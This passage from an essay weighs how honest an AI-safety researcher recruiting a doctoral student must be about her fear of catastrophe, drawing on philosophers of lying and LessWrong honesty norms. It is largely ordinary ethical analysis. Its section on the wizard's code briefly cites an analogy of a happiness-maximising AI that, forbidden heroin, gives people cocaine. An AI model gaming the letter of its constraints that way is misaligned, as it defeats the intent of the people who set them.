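4. Failures in deployed systems must therefore be her main reason.

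Ben won't go through these steps consciously, and we can't blame him for the result. In *Liar!*, Webber (2013) argues that people in a conversation are obliged to assume that the others are cooperating, so they have to draw the inference. A recruiter who says that Ben "jumped to conclusions" is therefore blaming him for interpreting the pitch as any listener normally would.

Whether the sentence is also a lie depends on where we draw the line between what Ana says and what she suggests. Barber borrows the philosopher Jennifer Saul's rule that context adds to what a speaker has said only if the words alone are too incomplete to be true or false. When a child asked about his homework says "I've finished", the words need "my homework" to make sense, so he is lying if he hasn't done it. But suppose a woman who wants people to think she grew up as an orphan says that when she was two, her parents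 went to the top of their high-rise and jumped. In fact they jumped on a trampoline on the roof. "Jumped" is complete without "off", so by Saul's rule she has misled people but hasn't lied.

"I do this because deployed systems fail" is also complete as it stands, and Ben adds the word "mainly" himself. Deployed systems account for none of Ana's motivation, so the sentence is false even without "mainly". If they accounted for even a twentieth of it, the sentence would be true and only the suggestion that they are her main reason would be false. Few people would understand "I do this because" as "this is worth doing because", the reading that could make the sentence true. The stricter listener, who calls the minor-reason pitch a lie, has the better case. If a recruiter had mixed motives, the same words would be misleading rather than a lie.

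Barber suspects that nobody can draw a firm line between saying and suggesting, and thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to the distinction. He proposes a category called communicative dishonesty, which covers false things a speaker either states or insinuates. Ana expresses a false account of her motive whether she states it or insinuates it, so we can judge the minor-reason pitch without settling exactly what "because" means.

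The recruiter could easily prevent the misunderstanding. Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, such as "though that isn't my main reason". Ana can test her pitch by imagining it with those words added. If they would spoil it, she is probably relying on a false impression.

The silent pitch is harder to judge because Ana says nothing about her motive. What Ben concludes depends on what he expects to hear. In five minutes at a poster, he expects to learn what the project is about, so he will conclude little or nothing if she doesn't mention her views on extinction. If they spend an hour discussing why her group chooses the problems it does, he will expect her to mention the deciding reason, and by leaving it out she suggests that there isn't one.

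The name Ana uses for her field also matters, because "AI safety" gives Ben some warning and "reliability research" gives him less. If he says he is glad nobody here is into "the doom stuff" and she stays silent, she confirms a belief she knows is false.

People can also create a false impression without saying anything. Barber mentions Kant's example of putting his luggage outside the front door so that his neighbours would think he was leaving town. Ana would be doing something similar if she took her essays on catastrophe off her website the day before Ben was due to look at it. The pitch would still contain no false sentence, but she would have done more than withhold her motive.

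### Whether misleading is better than lying

Recruiters sometimes defend a pitch by saying that every word of it was true. The strength of this defence depends on whether misleading someone is any better than lying to them, and philosophers disagree about that. Suppose that deployed systems do play a small part in Ana's motivation, so that the minor-reason pitch is misleading but not a lie.

In *Just Go Ahead and Lie* (2012), Saul argues that, all else being equal, misleading is no better than lying. As Barber reconstructs her argument, the difference between them could matter only because of the outcome, the motive or the method, but the outcome and the motive can be the same, and the difference in method is trivial.

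One of Barber's examples shows the appeal of the view that misleading someone is no better than lying to them. A man has packed someone's parachute so that it will fail. When the victim asks whether he packed it properly, he could say yes, or he could roll his eyes and say that no, he tied a knot in it and just stuffed it in. The second answer is literally true, but the victim takes it for a joke and jumps. It would be strange to think better of the murderer because he used sarcasm. Saul compares deception with violence, where we care much more about whether someone acted in self-defence than about whether he used a knife or his fists.

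Barber replies that the method sometimes matters. If I want your bicycle, it matters whether I ask for it or take it at night, even if my motive and the result are the same. But he agrees with Saul that the difference between lying and misleading doesn't matter in this way.

Webber thinks the distinction between lying and misleading is worth preserving. If Ben discovers that Ana misled him, he will be careful about what she suggests, but he can still ask her a direct question and believe the answer. If he discovers that she lied, he can trust neither what she suggests nor what she states. Lying therefore does more damage to people's ability to rely on each other for information, which everybody needs, and Webber concludes that we should condemn it more strongly than misleading.

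Webber's example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former British Home Secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times within two minutes. Howard never answered yes or no. Viewers could see that he had tried to suggest something false, but also that he would not state a falsehood to protect himself. Webber thinks this may even have made Howard's plain statements more credible.

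Barber objects that Webber can't conclude that lying is worse just because it damages both kinds of trust. Every Luger is a gun, but that doesn't make killing with a Luger worse than killing with a gun. The comparison seems a little unfair to Webber, because using a Luger adds nothing to the harm, whereas losing trust in someone's statements as well as her hints is a further loss. Experiments on people who discover that they were told misleading truths can help measure how large that loss is in practice.

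Rees (2014), in *Better Lie!*, takes the opposite view from Webber. A liar relies on the listener accepting what she says. Someone who misleads also relies on the listener to work out what she means, so she exploits more of his trust. On this view the minor-reason pitch is especially bad, because Ana gets Ben to infer the false belief himself by doing what a good listener should.

Webber's argument is strongest against the denying pitch. Ben's best check is to ask Ana directly, and once she answers with a denial, he can't learn the truth from her. Asking gives him little protection against the minor-reason pitch, because he has to suspect something before he asks, and the pitch works by giving him no reason to. Rees seems to have noticed a problem here that Webber's account underrates.

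None of these philosophers' arguments excuses a recruiter for misleading someone just because her words were true. They disagree about whether lying or misleading is worse when somebody feels she has to deceive. Webber himself says that some misleading speech is worse than some lies, because the stakes matter. Lying to keep a birthday party secret does less harm than misleading a student about how he will spend the next few years. Some writers on AI safety go further and drop the distinction. *On lies and liars* counts omission and misdirection as lies because they predictably leave people more wrong.

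### Whether Ben has a claim to know the motive

A material fact is one that would change the listener's decision if he knew it, so whether Ana's motive is material depends on Ben. Ana can't tell by looking at him whether he would join her anyway, refuse to work with anyone who takes extinction seriously, or become much keener.

Doctors face the same difficulty when deciding which risks to mention before an operation. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an American federal appeals court told them to consider whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to the risk. This test is easier to apply than guessing what one patient thinks. It is also slightly broader, because a fact can be significant without changing the decision.

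By this standard, Ana's motive is clearly material to a doctorate, because it will steer the work for years. It is hardly material to whether Ben reads one of her papers, because it doesn't affect the quality of the experiments. A pitch that omits her motive can therefore be fine at a poster session but misleading when he is deciding whether to join.

People aren't always entitled to material facts. If Ana were seriously ill, that might change Ben's decision too, but she would have good reason to keep the diagnosis private, and she could tell him what he needs to know by warning him that she may be away for long periods. A person's fear of catastrophe is much less private than her medical history, and no shorter warning could replace disclosing it. "I may drop this line of work if I stop thinking it matters" comes close, but Ben would immediately want to know why she thinks it matters.

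In *On Duties*, Cicero imagines a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine, knowing that other ships are on their way with more. He asks whether the merchant may keep quiet and sell at the famine price. Cicero has one Stoic, Diogenes of Babylon, argue that a seller need only declare the defects that the law requires and otherwise avoid deceit. Another, Antipater, says that the merchant should tell the buyers everything. Cicero sides with Antipater. He says that silence becomes concealment when you keep people from knowing something for your own profit and it is in their interest to know it.

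Ana gains a collaborator for a purpose that Ben has not had the chance to accept or reject, even if she isn't seeking a profit. She believes she is helping to prevent a disaster that would kill him along with everyone else, and telling him so would take about thirty seconds. Ben also has a stronger claim to be told than the people buying grain. They lost some money on one sale, while she is inviting him to trust her judgement, which he will follow for years.

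In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a way to test excuses for deception. Before lying, a person should look for an honest alternative, weigh the moral reasons on each side, and then ask how a public of reasonable people would judge the excuse. That public must include people who take the perspective of those being deceived, since liars tend to find their own reasons convincing. Bok wrote mainly about lies, but this last step is also useful for judging silence.

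*Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) describes a survey published in 1961 that illustrates the test. Of the doctors surveyed, 90% said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, although they had no evidence for this. The doctors could hardly have told patients about this policy, because patients who knew about it would no longer have been reassured when a doctor said they were fine, even if it was true.

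The test allows some kinds of concealment. Police can announce that they use unmarked cars, and drivers can approve of this without knowing which cars are the police's. Surprise parties are acceptable for similar reasons. People can know about the general practice and agree to it, even though each instance works only if they don't know about it.

Ana could publish this policy: "We start with the technical problem. Before you commit to anything, we'll tell you why we work on it." Few students would object, and the approach would work just as well after they had read it. A policy of never mentioning the motive would do worse, because any student who read it would ask what the motive was. For the minor-reason pitch, she would have to write: "We say that we're worried about deployed systems, because our real reason puts people off." That pitch would stop working once students had read the policy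 behind it, and so would the denying pitch.

The weak point in Bok's test is its reliance on a reasonable public, because a recruiter can imagine a public that agrees with her. If Ana imagines people who are convinced that the world is in danger, they may well forgive a small deception that helps to save it. She should instead imagine Ben four years later, with a thesis on a subject he might not have chosen. Critch's onion test and Yudkowsky's meta-honesty are attempts to find rules that depend less on an imagined audience.

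Ana can also manipulate Ben without making any false claim. In "Manipulative Actions" (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that to manipulate someone is to try to move his beliefs, desires or emotions away from what you regard as the ideal for him. A salesman does this when he makes a customer anxious about a danger that he privately considers trivial. Ana believes that the risk of catastrophe is by far the most important reason to study robustness. If she steers the conversation so that Ben never thinks of that risk, she is manipulating him by Noggle's definition, because she is trying to make him weigh the reasons in a way she thinks is wrong.

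But suppose she thinks Ben is prejudiced against people who talk about extinction, and that hearing her motive would make him dismiss good research. Keeping quiet would then move him closer to what she considers a sound judgement of the work, so she would not be manipulating him under Noggle's definition. She might even feel she was doing him a favour.

### Stephen John's case against full openness

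The philosopher Stephen John has defended something very like this for scientists who speak to the public. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he uses the case of climate science to argue that they have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

Most people can't assess the evidence on climate change for themselves. On John's account, as Figdor and Moore explain it, people must hold two beliefs before they can learn from scientists. The first is that scientific institutions are working properly, so that what scientists announce has met scientific standards. The second is that claims meeting those standards deserve acceptance. Climate sceptics usually accept the second and doubt the first.

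According to John, openness can make those doubts worse, because many people misunderstand how good science works. In 2009 someone released a large number of emails between climate scientists. One described using a "trick" to "hide the decline", and another discussed keeping two papers out of a major report. Moore says that on closer inspection the emails showed nothing like corruption or fraud. But they looked terrible to people who imagined that scientists never quarrel or take shortcuts, and those people had less reason than before to trust well-supported conclusions.

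John therefore allows scientists to "well-lead" the public, which means bringing people to true beliefs by methods that are not fully honest. Scientists might leave out uncertainties or give a more precise figure than they have. He imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that there is a pack. The villagers come running, and they are right to, because the sheep are in danger.

Ana could adapt this. Ben wrongly thinks of people who fear an AI catastrophe as something like a cult. If he learns that she is one of them, he will stop listening to sound arguments about robustness. So she should let him hear the arguments without that distraction.

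John is partly right, in that a scientist's private beliefs often don't affect whether her claims are well founded. Figdor discusses his example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately, so her pupils learn the truth despite her beliefs. Similarly, Ana can give a talk about why models fail on unfamiliar inputs without announcing her own estimate of the risk, because the audience doesn't need it to judge the experiments.

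But Ana is asking Ben to join her as well as to believe something about models, and no scientific institution has established that he should join. John defends well-leading for claims that have met scientific standards. Neither Ana's 20% nor her belief that robustness research will reduce the risk comes close to meeting them. John also rejects what he calls "wishful speaking", which Figdor describes as communicating, for ends other than knowledge, claims that are not well established. A recruiter who oversells her project to get a collaborator is engaging in wishful speaking.

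Figdor thinks John's own objection to wishful speaking, that it treats people's beliefs as mere means, also counts against well-leading. The shepherd treats the villagers' beliefs the same way, and Figdor sees no moral difference in his wanting them to believe something true. The villagers might have brought the right number of people if he had told them about one wolf. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, calling it a form of paternalism.

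Moore makes two practical objections. Well-leading can't work if the speaker admits to it, so it fails for the same reason as the doctors' silence about cancer. It also works only on people who already trust the speaker. John recommends it for a suspicious public, but suspicious people are the most likely to look for what the speaker has left out. If Ana is right that Ben distrusts people like her, her method will confirm his distrust when he finds out.

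Ana might fall back on arguing that Ben should judge her by her results, not her motives. Moore describes a similar argument by the economist Andrea Prat. Investors who look only at a fund manager's yearly returns may do better than those who demand an explanation of his strategy, because a manager who has to explain himself will do what investors expect instead of what he thinks best. The argument has some merit. If Ana's students constantly questioned her reasons, she might start choosing conventional problems to keep them happy. But an investor can check last year's returns and withdraw his money, whereas Ben's thesis doesn't exist yet and he can't get back the years he spends on it.

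Ben could also talk to Ana's current students. Moore points out that people rarely judge experts without help and often rely on others who have looked more closely, as many people affected by AIDS relied on the activist group ACT UP to scrutinise medical research. It is therefore less important for Ana to explain everything herself, provided she doesn't ask her students to keep quiet.

Being open can still make Ben trust Ana less. *Lying increases trust in science* reports that people trust science more when scientists are open about good news and less when they are open about bad news. It proposes teaching people that science is fallible, so that bad news no longer shocks them. This may work, since *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* cites research suggesting that ordinary audiences can understand uncertainty when someone explains it well. Ben, a doctoral student in machine learning,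 should find uncertainty easier to understand than most people do. If he thinks that everyone who fears a catastrophe belongs to a cult, Ana can correct him by explaining how she arrived at her estimate and where other researchers think she goes wrong. Even if she explains this well, she may fail to persuade him, sometimes because of his prejudice rather than her argument.

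## Applying the rationalist honesty tests

The rationalist community is a loose group around the online forum LessWrong, and many people who work on AI safety belong to the group or read the forum. Members have proposed several honesty tests that a recruiter can apply to herself. The wizard's code forbids false statements. Meta-honesty adds a duty to be frank about when one would lie. A recruiter passes the onion test if newcomers won't be shocked by what they discover later. Deep honesty rules out choosing one's words to steer the listener. Each test demands more of Ana than the one before, except that meta-honesty permits a few lies that the wizard's code forbids.

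### The wizard's code

In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky (2018) describes the rule he grew up with by referring to Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, where a wizard may withhold the truth or tell it subtly, but anything he states is true. The rule forbids saying something you believe is literally false when people will probably go on thinking that you believe it. It allows jokes, even if the listener needs ten seconds to get them.

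Yudkowsky gives three reasons for following the code. People who have seen you keep it can believe you when it matters, since you would have to break a serious commitment to deceive them. Checking every sentence trains you to notice when you are fooling yourself. He also finds it good for the soul, though he admits he may be generalising from his own case.

The full and silent pitches pass, and the denying pitch fails. The minor-reason pitch also fails, because Ana says "I do this because deployed systems fail" when those failures are not part of her motive. It would pass if she cut "I do this because" and opened with "Deployed systems fail." Nothing in that version is false, but Ben would still come away with nearly the same wrong idea of why she does the work.

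Zack Davis thinks such rules usually go wrong this way. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases*, Davis (2019) points out that "Is this statement literally true?" can mean either whether the statement is true as the audience will understand it or only whether some reading of it is true. The first is hard to establish, and the second rules out very little. Davis so rarely needed to tell an unambiguous lie that he couldn't remember when he had last told one.

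He compares the problem to one in AI. If developers forbid a happiness-maximising system from giving people heroin, it will give them cocaine, the nearest thing they forgot to forbid. Similarly, someone who has a strong incentive to deceive but has sworn not to lie may get very good at misleading people with true sentences while feeling honest.

His main example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government science institute wants to discredit a new alloy. The institute announces that a crack may possibly appear after heavy use, and that nobody can entirely rule out some unknown molecular reaction. Davis imagines the young scientist who drafted the announcement. The alloy has beaten steel in every test, but his boss expects something damaging, so he checks that each sentence is literally true. They all are, but the public concludes that the metal is dangerous. Ana could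 do much the same by telling Ben that she hates seeing models break, that hospitals need reliable software and that her group is very practical.

Yudkowsky also wondered whether the code did anyone else much good or just let him feel ethical. He cites a paper reporting seven experiments, with 3,883 participants, on lies told to help the listener. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell such a lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. Ana would probably feel much better about staying silent about her motive than about denying it, and Ben might not agree. But a lie about her motive would mainly serve her own purpose, unlike the lies in the experiments, so Ben would have less reason to prefer it to silence.

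### How meta-honesty works

Yudkowsky looked for an alternative to the rule "never lie" because he would not always keep it. If Gestapo officers asked whether he had Jews hidden in his attic, he would lie, and he expects even extremely honest people to agree with him. Someone who would lie in that case can't truthfully promise never to lie. The rule also favours quick talkers. When asked "How are you?" on a bad day, a quick talker can say "Getting along", but a slower one has to choose between a false "Fine" and an awkward silence.

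An obvious alternative is to refuse to answer. Glomarization means replying that you can neither confirm nor deny something, even when you have nothing to hide, because a reply you gave only when you had a secret would reveal that you had one. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

Suppose Yudkowsky spent last night hiding a man wanted for selling marijuana, and a friend asks what he was doing. Refusing to answer would give him away unless he also refused after every night he spent at home. Refusing whether or not there is something to hide is called Glomarization. He might someday need to hide so many things that this policy would leave him hardly able to answer any question, and federal agents who had never heard of it wouldn't be impressed. Glomarization does work for narrow subjects where people expect it,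 such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons.

Ana could try it by never telling anyone why she chooses her projects. But she would have to refuse to answer colleagues who share her fears as well as students who don't, and she could never again explain in public why she thinks robustness matters.

Meta-honesty replaces the ban on lies with two rules. The rule for ordinary conduct is to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person. Before telling a lie, you ask whether you would publicly defend it as one that even such a person should tell, and whether that defence would satisfy someone who had never heard of meta-honesty. Yudkowsky stresses that a lie doesn't become acceptable just because you would admit to telling lies like it.

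The other rule applies when someone asks when you would lie. It requires you to try to give an accurate picture and never to lie about it. Suppose a friend knows that Yudkowsky would lie to protect a fugitive, but would only say "Sorry, I can't tell you" to protect a secret date. If he says he stayed at home, the friend can rule out the date but not the fugitive.

People could abuse such questions to extract facts. Someone who asks whether you would lie about robbing a bank may want to know whether you robbed one. So Yudkowsky tells the questioner to keep to general cases and allows the other person to answer a more abstract question or to decline. People should sometimes decline even when they have nothing to hide, for the same reason as with the submarines. If someone says outright that she can't continue under these rules and the questioner keeps pressing, she may lie, because she has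 already warned him not to rely on her answers.

Ana would find it hard to defend the denying pitch under the ordinary rule. In Yudkowsky's example, the Gestapo would use the truth to kill a fugitive, whereas Ben would use it to decide what to do with his own career. Ana might reply that she is trying to save everyone rather than one fugitive, but one more doctoral student changes the chance of a catastrophe very little. The rule also requires her to be willing to defend the lie in public, and if she did, students would have good reason to doubt anyone in AI safety who denied being afraid of extinction.

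### What the post says about misleading truths

Yudkowsky's wording is inconsistent about misleading people with true statements. His opening summary requires honesty about when you would "lie or mislead", but his fuller statement of the rule mentions only lying. The difference matters to Ana because the pitches she is most tempted to use contain few or no lies. Under the fuller statement, she could assure Ben that she would never lie to a student about her motives while planning to mislead him about them. Under the summary, she would have to admit the plan if Ben asked about both lying and misleading.

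The rule for ordinary conduct doesn't expressly forbid misleading truths either. An unusually honest person presumably wouldn't deceive a student about why she was recruiting him, but we have to make that judgement ourselves. Yudkowsky treats technical truth as less bad than lying. He says that if he had robbed a bank during a temporary mental breakdown, he would probably try to get by with technically true statements or refusals to answer, and might in the end hide the robbery to protect his work.

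Yudkowsky makes an exception that fits Ben rather well. He would have to tell people who cooperate with him whether he might break down again, if this is directly important to them. Ben is considering years of cooperation with Ana, and her motive will affect what they work on. If Yudkowsky would owe his collaborators the truth about a breakdown, it is hard to see why Ana could give hers a false account of her reasons. The minor-reason pitch therefore fails on the most natural reading of meta-honesty, and removing "I do this because" doesn't change that if Ana removed the words to preserve the false impression.

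### The question Ben could ask

Ben could apply these tests without jargon by asking, "Would you tell me your main reason if you thought it would put me off?" The question is about how Ana behaves in general. "Tell me" covers silence and misdirection as well as lies, so she can't use the gap in Yudkowsky's wording. "Would you lie to me about your reasons?" would be a worse question, because a recruiter who misleads people without lying could truthfully answer no.

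After the full pitch, Ana can say yes and point out that she has just done it. After the silent pitch, an honest answer might be, "Not at a poster session, but I'd tell you before you decided anything, and I'll tell you now if you want." Ben would then know there was something to ask about.

The question is much more awkward after the minor-reason pitch. She would honestly have to answer, "No, I'd give you a reason I thought you'd like better", and Ben would remember what she had said about deployed systems. After the denying pitch, a truthful answer would expose the denial as false, and a false one would break the rule that Yudkowsky treats as absolute.

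Ana could decline to answer on the grounds that Ben was fishing for a fact. She would have a point, because a recruiter with an off-putting motive would find the question harder to answer than one without. But Yudkowsky meant refusals chiefly for conversations in which one side might use the answer against the other. In a dialogue he wrote between Harry Potter and Dumbledore, Harry says he refuses more readily when he is under suspicion, and would answer more fully if Dumbledore wanted to know whether they could "go to Mordor together". Ben's situation is much closer to the second case, because he is deciding whether to work with Ana. If she won't tell him even in general terms how she treats students, he should be slow to join her.

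### How well meta-honesty has worked

Davis thought a theory of when outright lies are acceptable had limited practical use, because people deceive each other in so many other ways. He also argued that a ban on lying does the most good between enemies, since friends usually gain from informing each other anyway, and an enemy who may only select truths can hurt you less than one who may invent things. In his view, Yudkowsky had put great effort into exceptions for exactly those dealings between enemies. Davis admitted that he had no better theory.

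His first point seems right about recruiters. Few of them would need the denying pitch, so Yudkowsky worked out his rules most carefully for the least common case. The point about enemies applies less here because Ana and Ben are not enemies.

Ben Pace, another LessWrong writer, admired the rule but doubted that a community could adopt it. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, reports that he had to read the post several times to understand it, and at first thought it permitted lying as long as one was open about it. He sketches a conversation in which two people who both know the term accuse each other of breaking rules that neither can define. He suggests that if someone asks to talk under the norms of meta-honesty, the other person should be free to drop the word and say what they mean. Pace later partly withdrew the argument about shared norms, saying he had failed to express something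 important in it. His advice is still good for Ana, because a student who had never visited LessWrong and heard her say "I'm meta-honest" would probably conclude that she lies sometimes.

In a comment on Pace's review, a reader argued that the two rules are separable, so someone could be completely open about when she lies and still lie often. Pace replied that he saw meta-honesty as a form of extreme honesty, not an addition to whatever standard a person already had. If the reader were right, Ana could announce that she misleads students about her motives and then do so, but Yudkowsky rules this out in capital letters.

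The best evidence about how the rules work in practice comes from GradientDissenter, a pseudonymous LessWrong user who kept to them for a little over four years. *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (2025) reports that almost nobody had asked when GradientDissenter would lie. Those who did were usually curious because GradientDissenter had mentioned the policy. They asked things like "would you tell me if you murdered someone", and lost interest once the answers became complicated. Only one person had asked in earnest about something that mattered.

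About four times, someone clearly believed GradientDissenter more readily because of the policy. GradientDissenter valued the known benefits at less than $1,000 and wouldn't recommend the practice to most people. The larger gain was that the policy broke GradientDissenter's habit of inventing excuses for being late and pretending to have heard of things.

Two of these observations are discouraging for Ana. GradientDissenter had hoped the policy would win the trust of wary people, but it was never much use outside the writer's circle in the San Francisco Bay Area. And when people doubted GradientDissenter, it was more often over knowledge than honesty. This is one person's recollection, and someone who recruited students for a living might get more questions, but it suggests that Ana can't count on Ben to ask.

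### The onion test

Critch's test applies whether or not anyone asks a question. *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* (Messinger and Critch, 2022) treats a person or an organisation as a set of layers that people get to know one after another. You pass if each layer hides what is inside it without misleading people about it. People who reach a deeper layer may learn new facts, but the kind of thing you were hiding shouldn't shock them.

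In one of their examples, a man says that he usually keeps his health private. He passes if a closer acquaintance later learns that he has gout and diabetes, but fails if the acquaintance learns that he runs a cocaine dealership. In another, someone asks whether she may take notes on a conversation. She fails if she then mocks each point in a group chat of twelve people, some of whom know the speaker. She could have passed by adding that she wanted to share her unfiltered thoughts with some colleagues.

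Critch explains why people fail the test without meaning to. Everyone tends to leave out whatever might cause friction with strangers, so the outer layer becomes blander than what is underneath. A recruiter who has watched students lose interest at the word "extinction" may stop using it long before she decides to conceal anything. The remedy is a signpost, a short remark about the kind of thing that hasn't been shared yet. Critch says he has worked this way since 2008 and has not lied since. Messinger uses the test more modestly, by asking what people would be shocked to discover and then making sure it won't shock them.

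Ana can do this by imagining Ben's first month in her group. At lunch, people talk about how likely it is that AI will kill everyone. If her poster described the work as AI safety, Ben would probably be unsurprised, because such fears have had so much publicity in 2026. If it described the work as reliability research for hospitals, he might feel like the person who found the group chat. The silent pitch could pass in the first case and fail in the second, even though Ana said the same words to him in both.

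Messinger and Critch accept that passing depends on what others expect as well as on what you conveyed. They say that if mocking group chats were normal, nobody would need a warning about them. They also mention the illusion of transparency, the tendency to think that other people can see what is obvious to you. Ana has spent years among people who worry about catastrophe, so she will probably overestimate how much Ben has guessed.

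Ana's minor-reason and denying pitches fail wherever she gives them, because the outer layer misleads about the inner one. The full pitch passes on her motive. But if she also expected AI to determine humanity's fate within two years, Ben would be shocked to learn this after starting a four-year thesis. She would then fail the test on that subject, even if she had been frank about the 20%.

### What readers objected to in the onion test

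One reader thought the cocaine example was badly chosen, since everybody expects criminals to keep quiet about their crimes. The reader suggested someone who doesn't tell partners about their sexually transmitted disease. This example also suits recruiting better, because the partner needs the information to make a decision. Ana's motive matters to Ben for the same reason.

Another reader pointed out that if passing depends on what people expect, someone who deals with sufficiently cynical people can hide almost anything and say that those people should have known what they were getting into. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noticed a similar flaw in the wizard's code. It forbids only falsehoods that people will think you believe, so a notorious liar could say anything he liked.

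The test can also be too strict. The same reader described a gay man in a country that criminalises gay sex. His neighbours might be horrified to learn about his private life, but he has done nothing dishonest by keeping it from them. Shock seems to be a useful warning sign but not enough to settle whether someone was dishonest. We also need to ask whether the listener had a claim to know the fact, and Ben has one when he is choosing a doctorate.

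A signpost can itself be patronising or uninformative. When a reader asked how the test would handle dangerous information, one of its two authors suggested saying "by default, I won't tell you things I think will make you worse off". Another reader found this arrogant and patronising, and said it gave no idea what was being hidden. Ana would face the same objections if she told Ben, "There are things I don't mention because they put students off." He would learn much more from a remark such as "I have some bigger worries about where AI is going".

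Messinger concedes that a signpost can reveal that you have a secret you need to protect. For example, a woman planning a surprise party can't say that she keeps her party plans private. Ana doesn't have that excuse, because nothing terrible happens if Ben learns that she has a further reason.

Olivia, a speaker in the LessWrong dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, describes nearly the same problem as Ana's. The dialogue is about people in AI policy who don't state their full beliefs, and she says she is often tempted to mention existential risk only briefly and move on to misuse by terrorists or foreign adversaries. A commenter asked whether this passed the onion test, and proposed that listeners who learned everything you think should not be surprised. In practice, this meant talking mostly about points of agreement while deliberately flagging that there were disagreements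 the listener could ask about. This is stricter than the original test, which requires only that listeners not be shocked. Ana's silent pitch would fail the stricter test unless she added such a flag or Ben already knew what she had left out.

### Deep honesty

*Deep Honesty* (2024), by three anonymous writers, sets an even stricter standard. It defines shallow honesty as avoiding false statements while choosing which truths to tell in order to get a result. Deep honesty means explaining what you actually believe and letting people respond as they see fit, which the paper describes as the opposite of managing their reactions.

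One of their examples of shallow honesty is searching for the message that makes an audience most concerned about AI risk, instead of the one that best explains your own concerns. Another is a traveller who truthfully tells an American border official that he is visiting friends but doesn't mention that he is also attending a conference on AI risk.

They think deep honesty often produces better results, for a reason that resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the object is worth. If Ana thinks of ten ways to open her pitch and guesses how well each would work, some guesses will be too high and others too low, and the opening that looks best is especially likely to be one she has overrated. If she explains her real thinking instead, Ben can use what he knows and she doesn't, for instance that he has worried about this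 for a year and was hoping someone would bring it up.

The writers also suspect that the most capable people notice a sales pitch and leave without saying why, so the recruiter never learns that the pitch drove them away. This is plausible, but they offer no data, and students who leave after a frank pitch may not explain themselves either.

Deep honesty doesn't require Ana to tell Ben everything. She can consider how much time he has and what he cares about, just as people needn't give a supermarket cashier the answer they would give a therapist. Whether the silent pitch passes therefore depends on why she leaves out her motive. If Ben has five minutes and wants to hear about the experiments, she can leave it out for his sake. If she leaves it out because it might put him off, she is managing his reaction, and the pitch fails. Even the full pitch could fail if she included the 20% only because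 she had found that candour impresses doctoral students.

Deep honesty therefore conflicts with some of the advice on framing. Baum wanted people to study AI designers and shape messages to appeal to them, which is close to the practice the three writers criticise. Hobbhahn's habit of explaining instead of convincing fits deep honesty well. Opening with a technical problem fits too, provided Ana does it because the problem helps Ben understand the worry.

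One reader argued that if you may hold back whenever frankness would be tactless or harmful, the rule applies only with your therapist and in LessWrong comments. Another noted that everyone omits nearly everything because time is short, and that people will always disagree about which omissions were relevant. Replying to a different reader, the writers said they meant information you think the listener would want, not whatever you have decided is relevant to him. This helps Ana decide what to tell Ben. She may not know whether he would want to hear about her fears, but she can mention them in a sentence and see whether he asks for more.

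A commenter on funding applications had a more practical worry, that frank applicants lose to ones who sound more confident unless funders reward frankness. Ana might likewise lose Ben to a colleague who talks only about exciting problems. She may have to accept that, and the writers admit that deep honesty is risky.

Somebody else pointed out that the border official has far more power than the traveller, who may have good reason to say as little as possible. Ana has more power than Ben because she is established and he is in his second year, so this objection gives only Ben some licence to be guarded.

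### Why the tests disagree about the silent pitch

The full pitch passes all four tests, and the denying pitch fails all four. The table gives results only for Ana's motive, not for anything else she might be hiding.

| Pitch | Wizard's code | Meta-honesty | Onion test | Deep honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, if she is explaining and not performing |
| Silent | Passes | Passes at a first meeting, if she answers questions about her policy truthfully | Depends on what Ben expects | Depends on why she is silent |
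| Minor-reason | Fails, but passes with four words cut | Fails on the most natural reading | Fails | Fails |
| Denying | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The tests give different results for the silent pitch because each applies to something different. The wizard's code applies to sentences, and Ana's sentences are true. Meta-honesty also covers her general policy, and an unusually honest person may well talk about her research for five minutes without giving her motive. The result of the onion test depends on whether Ben is shocked later, while deep honesty depends on Ana's purpose. She could pass the onion test and fail deep honesty if Ben had already guessed her motive and she had kept quiet in the hope that he hadn't. She could also fail the onion test and pass deep honesty if she had honestly misjudged how much he knew.

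The onion test seems the best of the four guides for Ben's decision about the doctorate, as long as we add that he needs the information to choose. Ana's good intentions won't help him if he only gets that information in his third year. Deep honesty is more useful to Ana while she is writing the pitch, because only she can notice when she drops a sentence for fear of how he will react.

An outsider judging the pitch needs only a recording to check it against the wizard's code. He would probably learn more from the onion test, which he could apply by asking Ana's current students what surprised them after they joined. He can't directly find out why she left something out. He can ask her, and meta-honesty would require her not to lie about her policy, but in GradientDissenter's experience hardly anyone asks.

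## Judging three documented cases

Outsiders can rarely compare a pitch with what the recruiter said elsewhere, but they can in three real cases. MIRI published two strategy conversations from 2013 and 2014, people involved with a well-known 2016 paper discussed it in public within weeks, and a dispute between Elon Musk and OpenAI made the founders' emails public. None of these cases matches Ana's exactly. Catastrophic risk is her only motive, while most of these people had several, and OpenAI's founders kept quiet about a plan rather than a fear.

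### The software-errors pitch

In January 2014, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, talked with Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, about why the institute had trouble interesting other researchers. MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased summary, so the wording may not be exactly theirs. Muehlhauser thought the main obstacle was that AI researchers had never studied the arguments about long-term risk and didn't want to spend time on them. Steinhardt put more of the blame on culture and communication. To motivate AI safety, he would point to the harm done by poorly engineered systems, add that people were increasingly relying on autonomous ones, and conclude that researchers had to work out how to avoid "unacceptable software errors".

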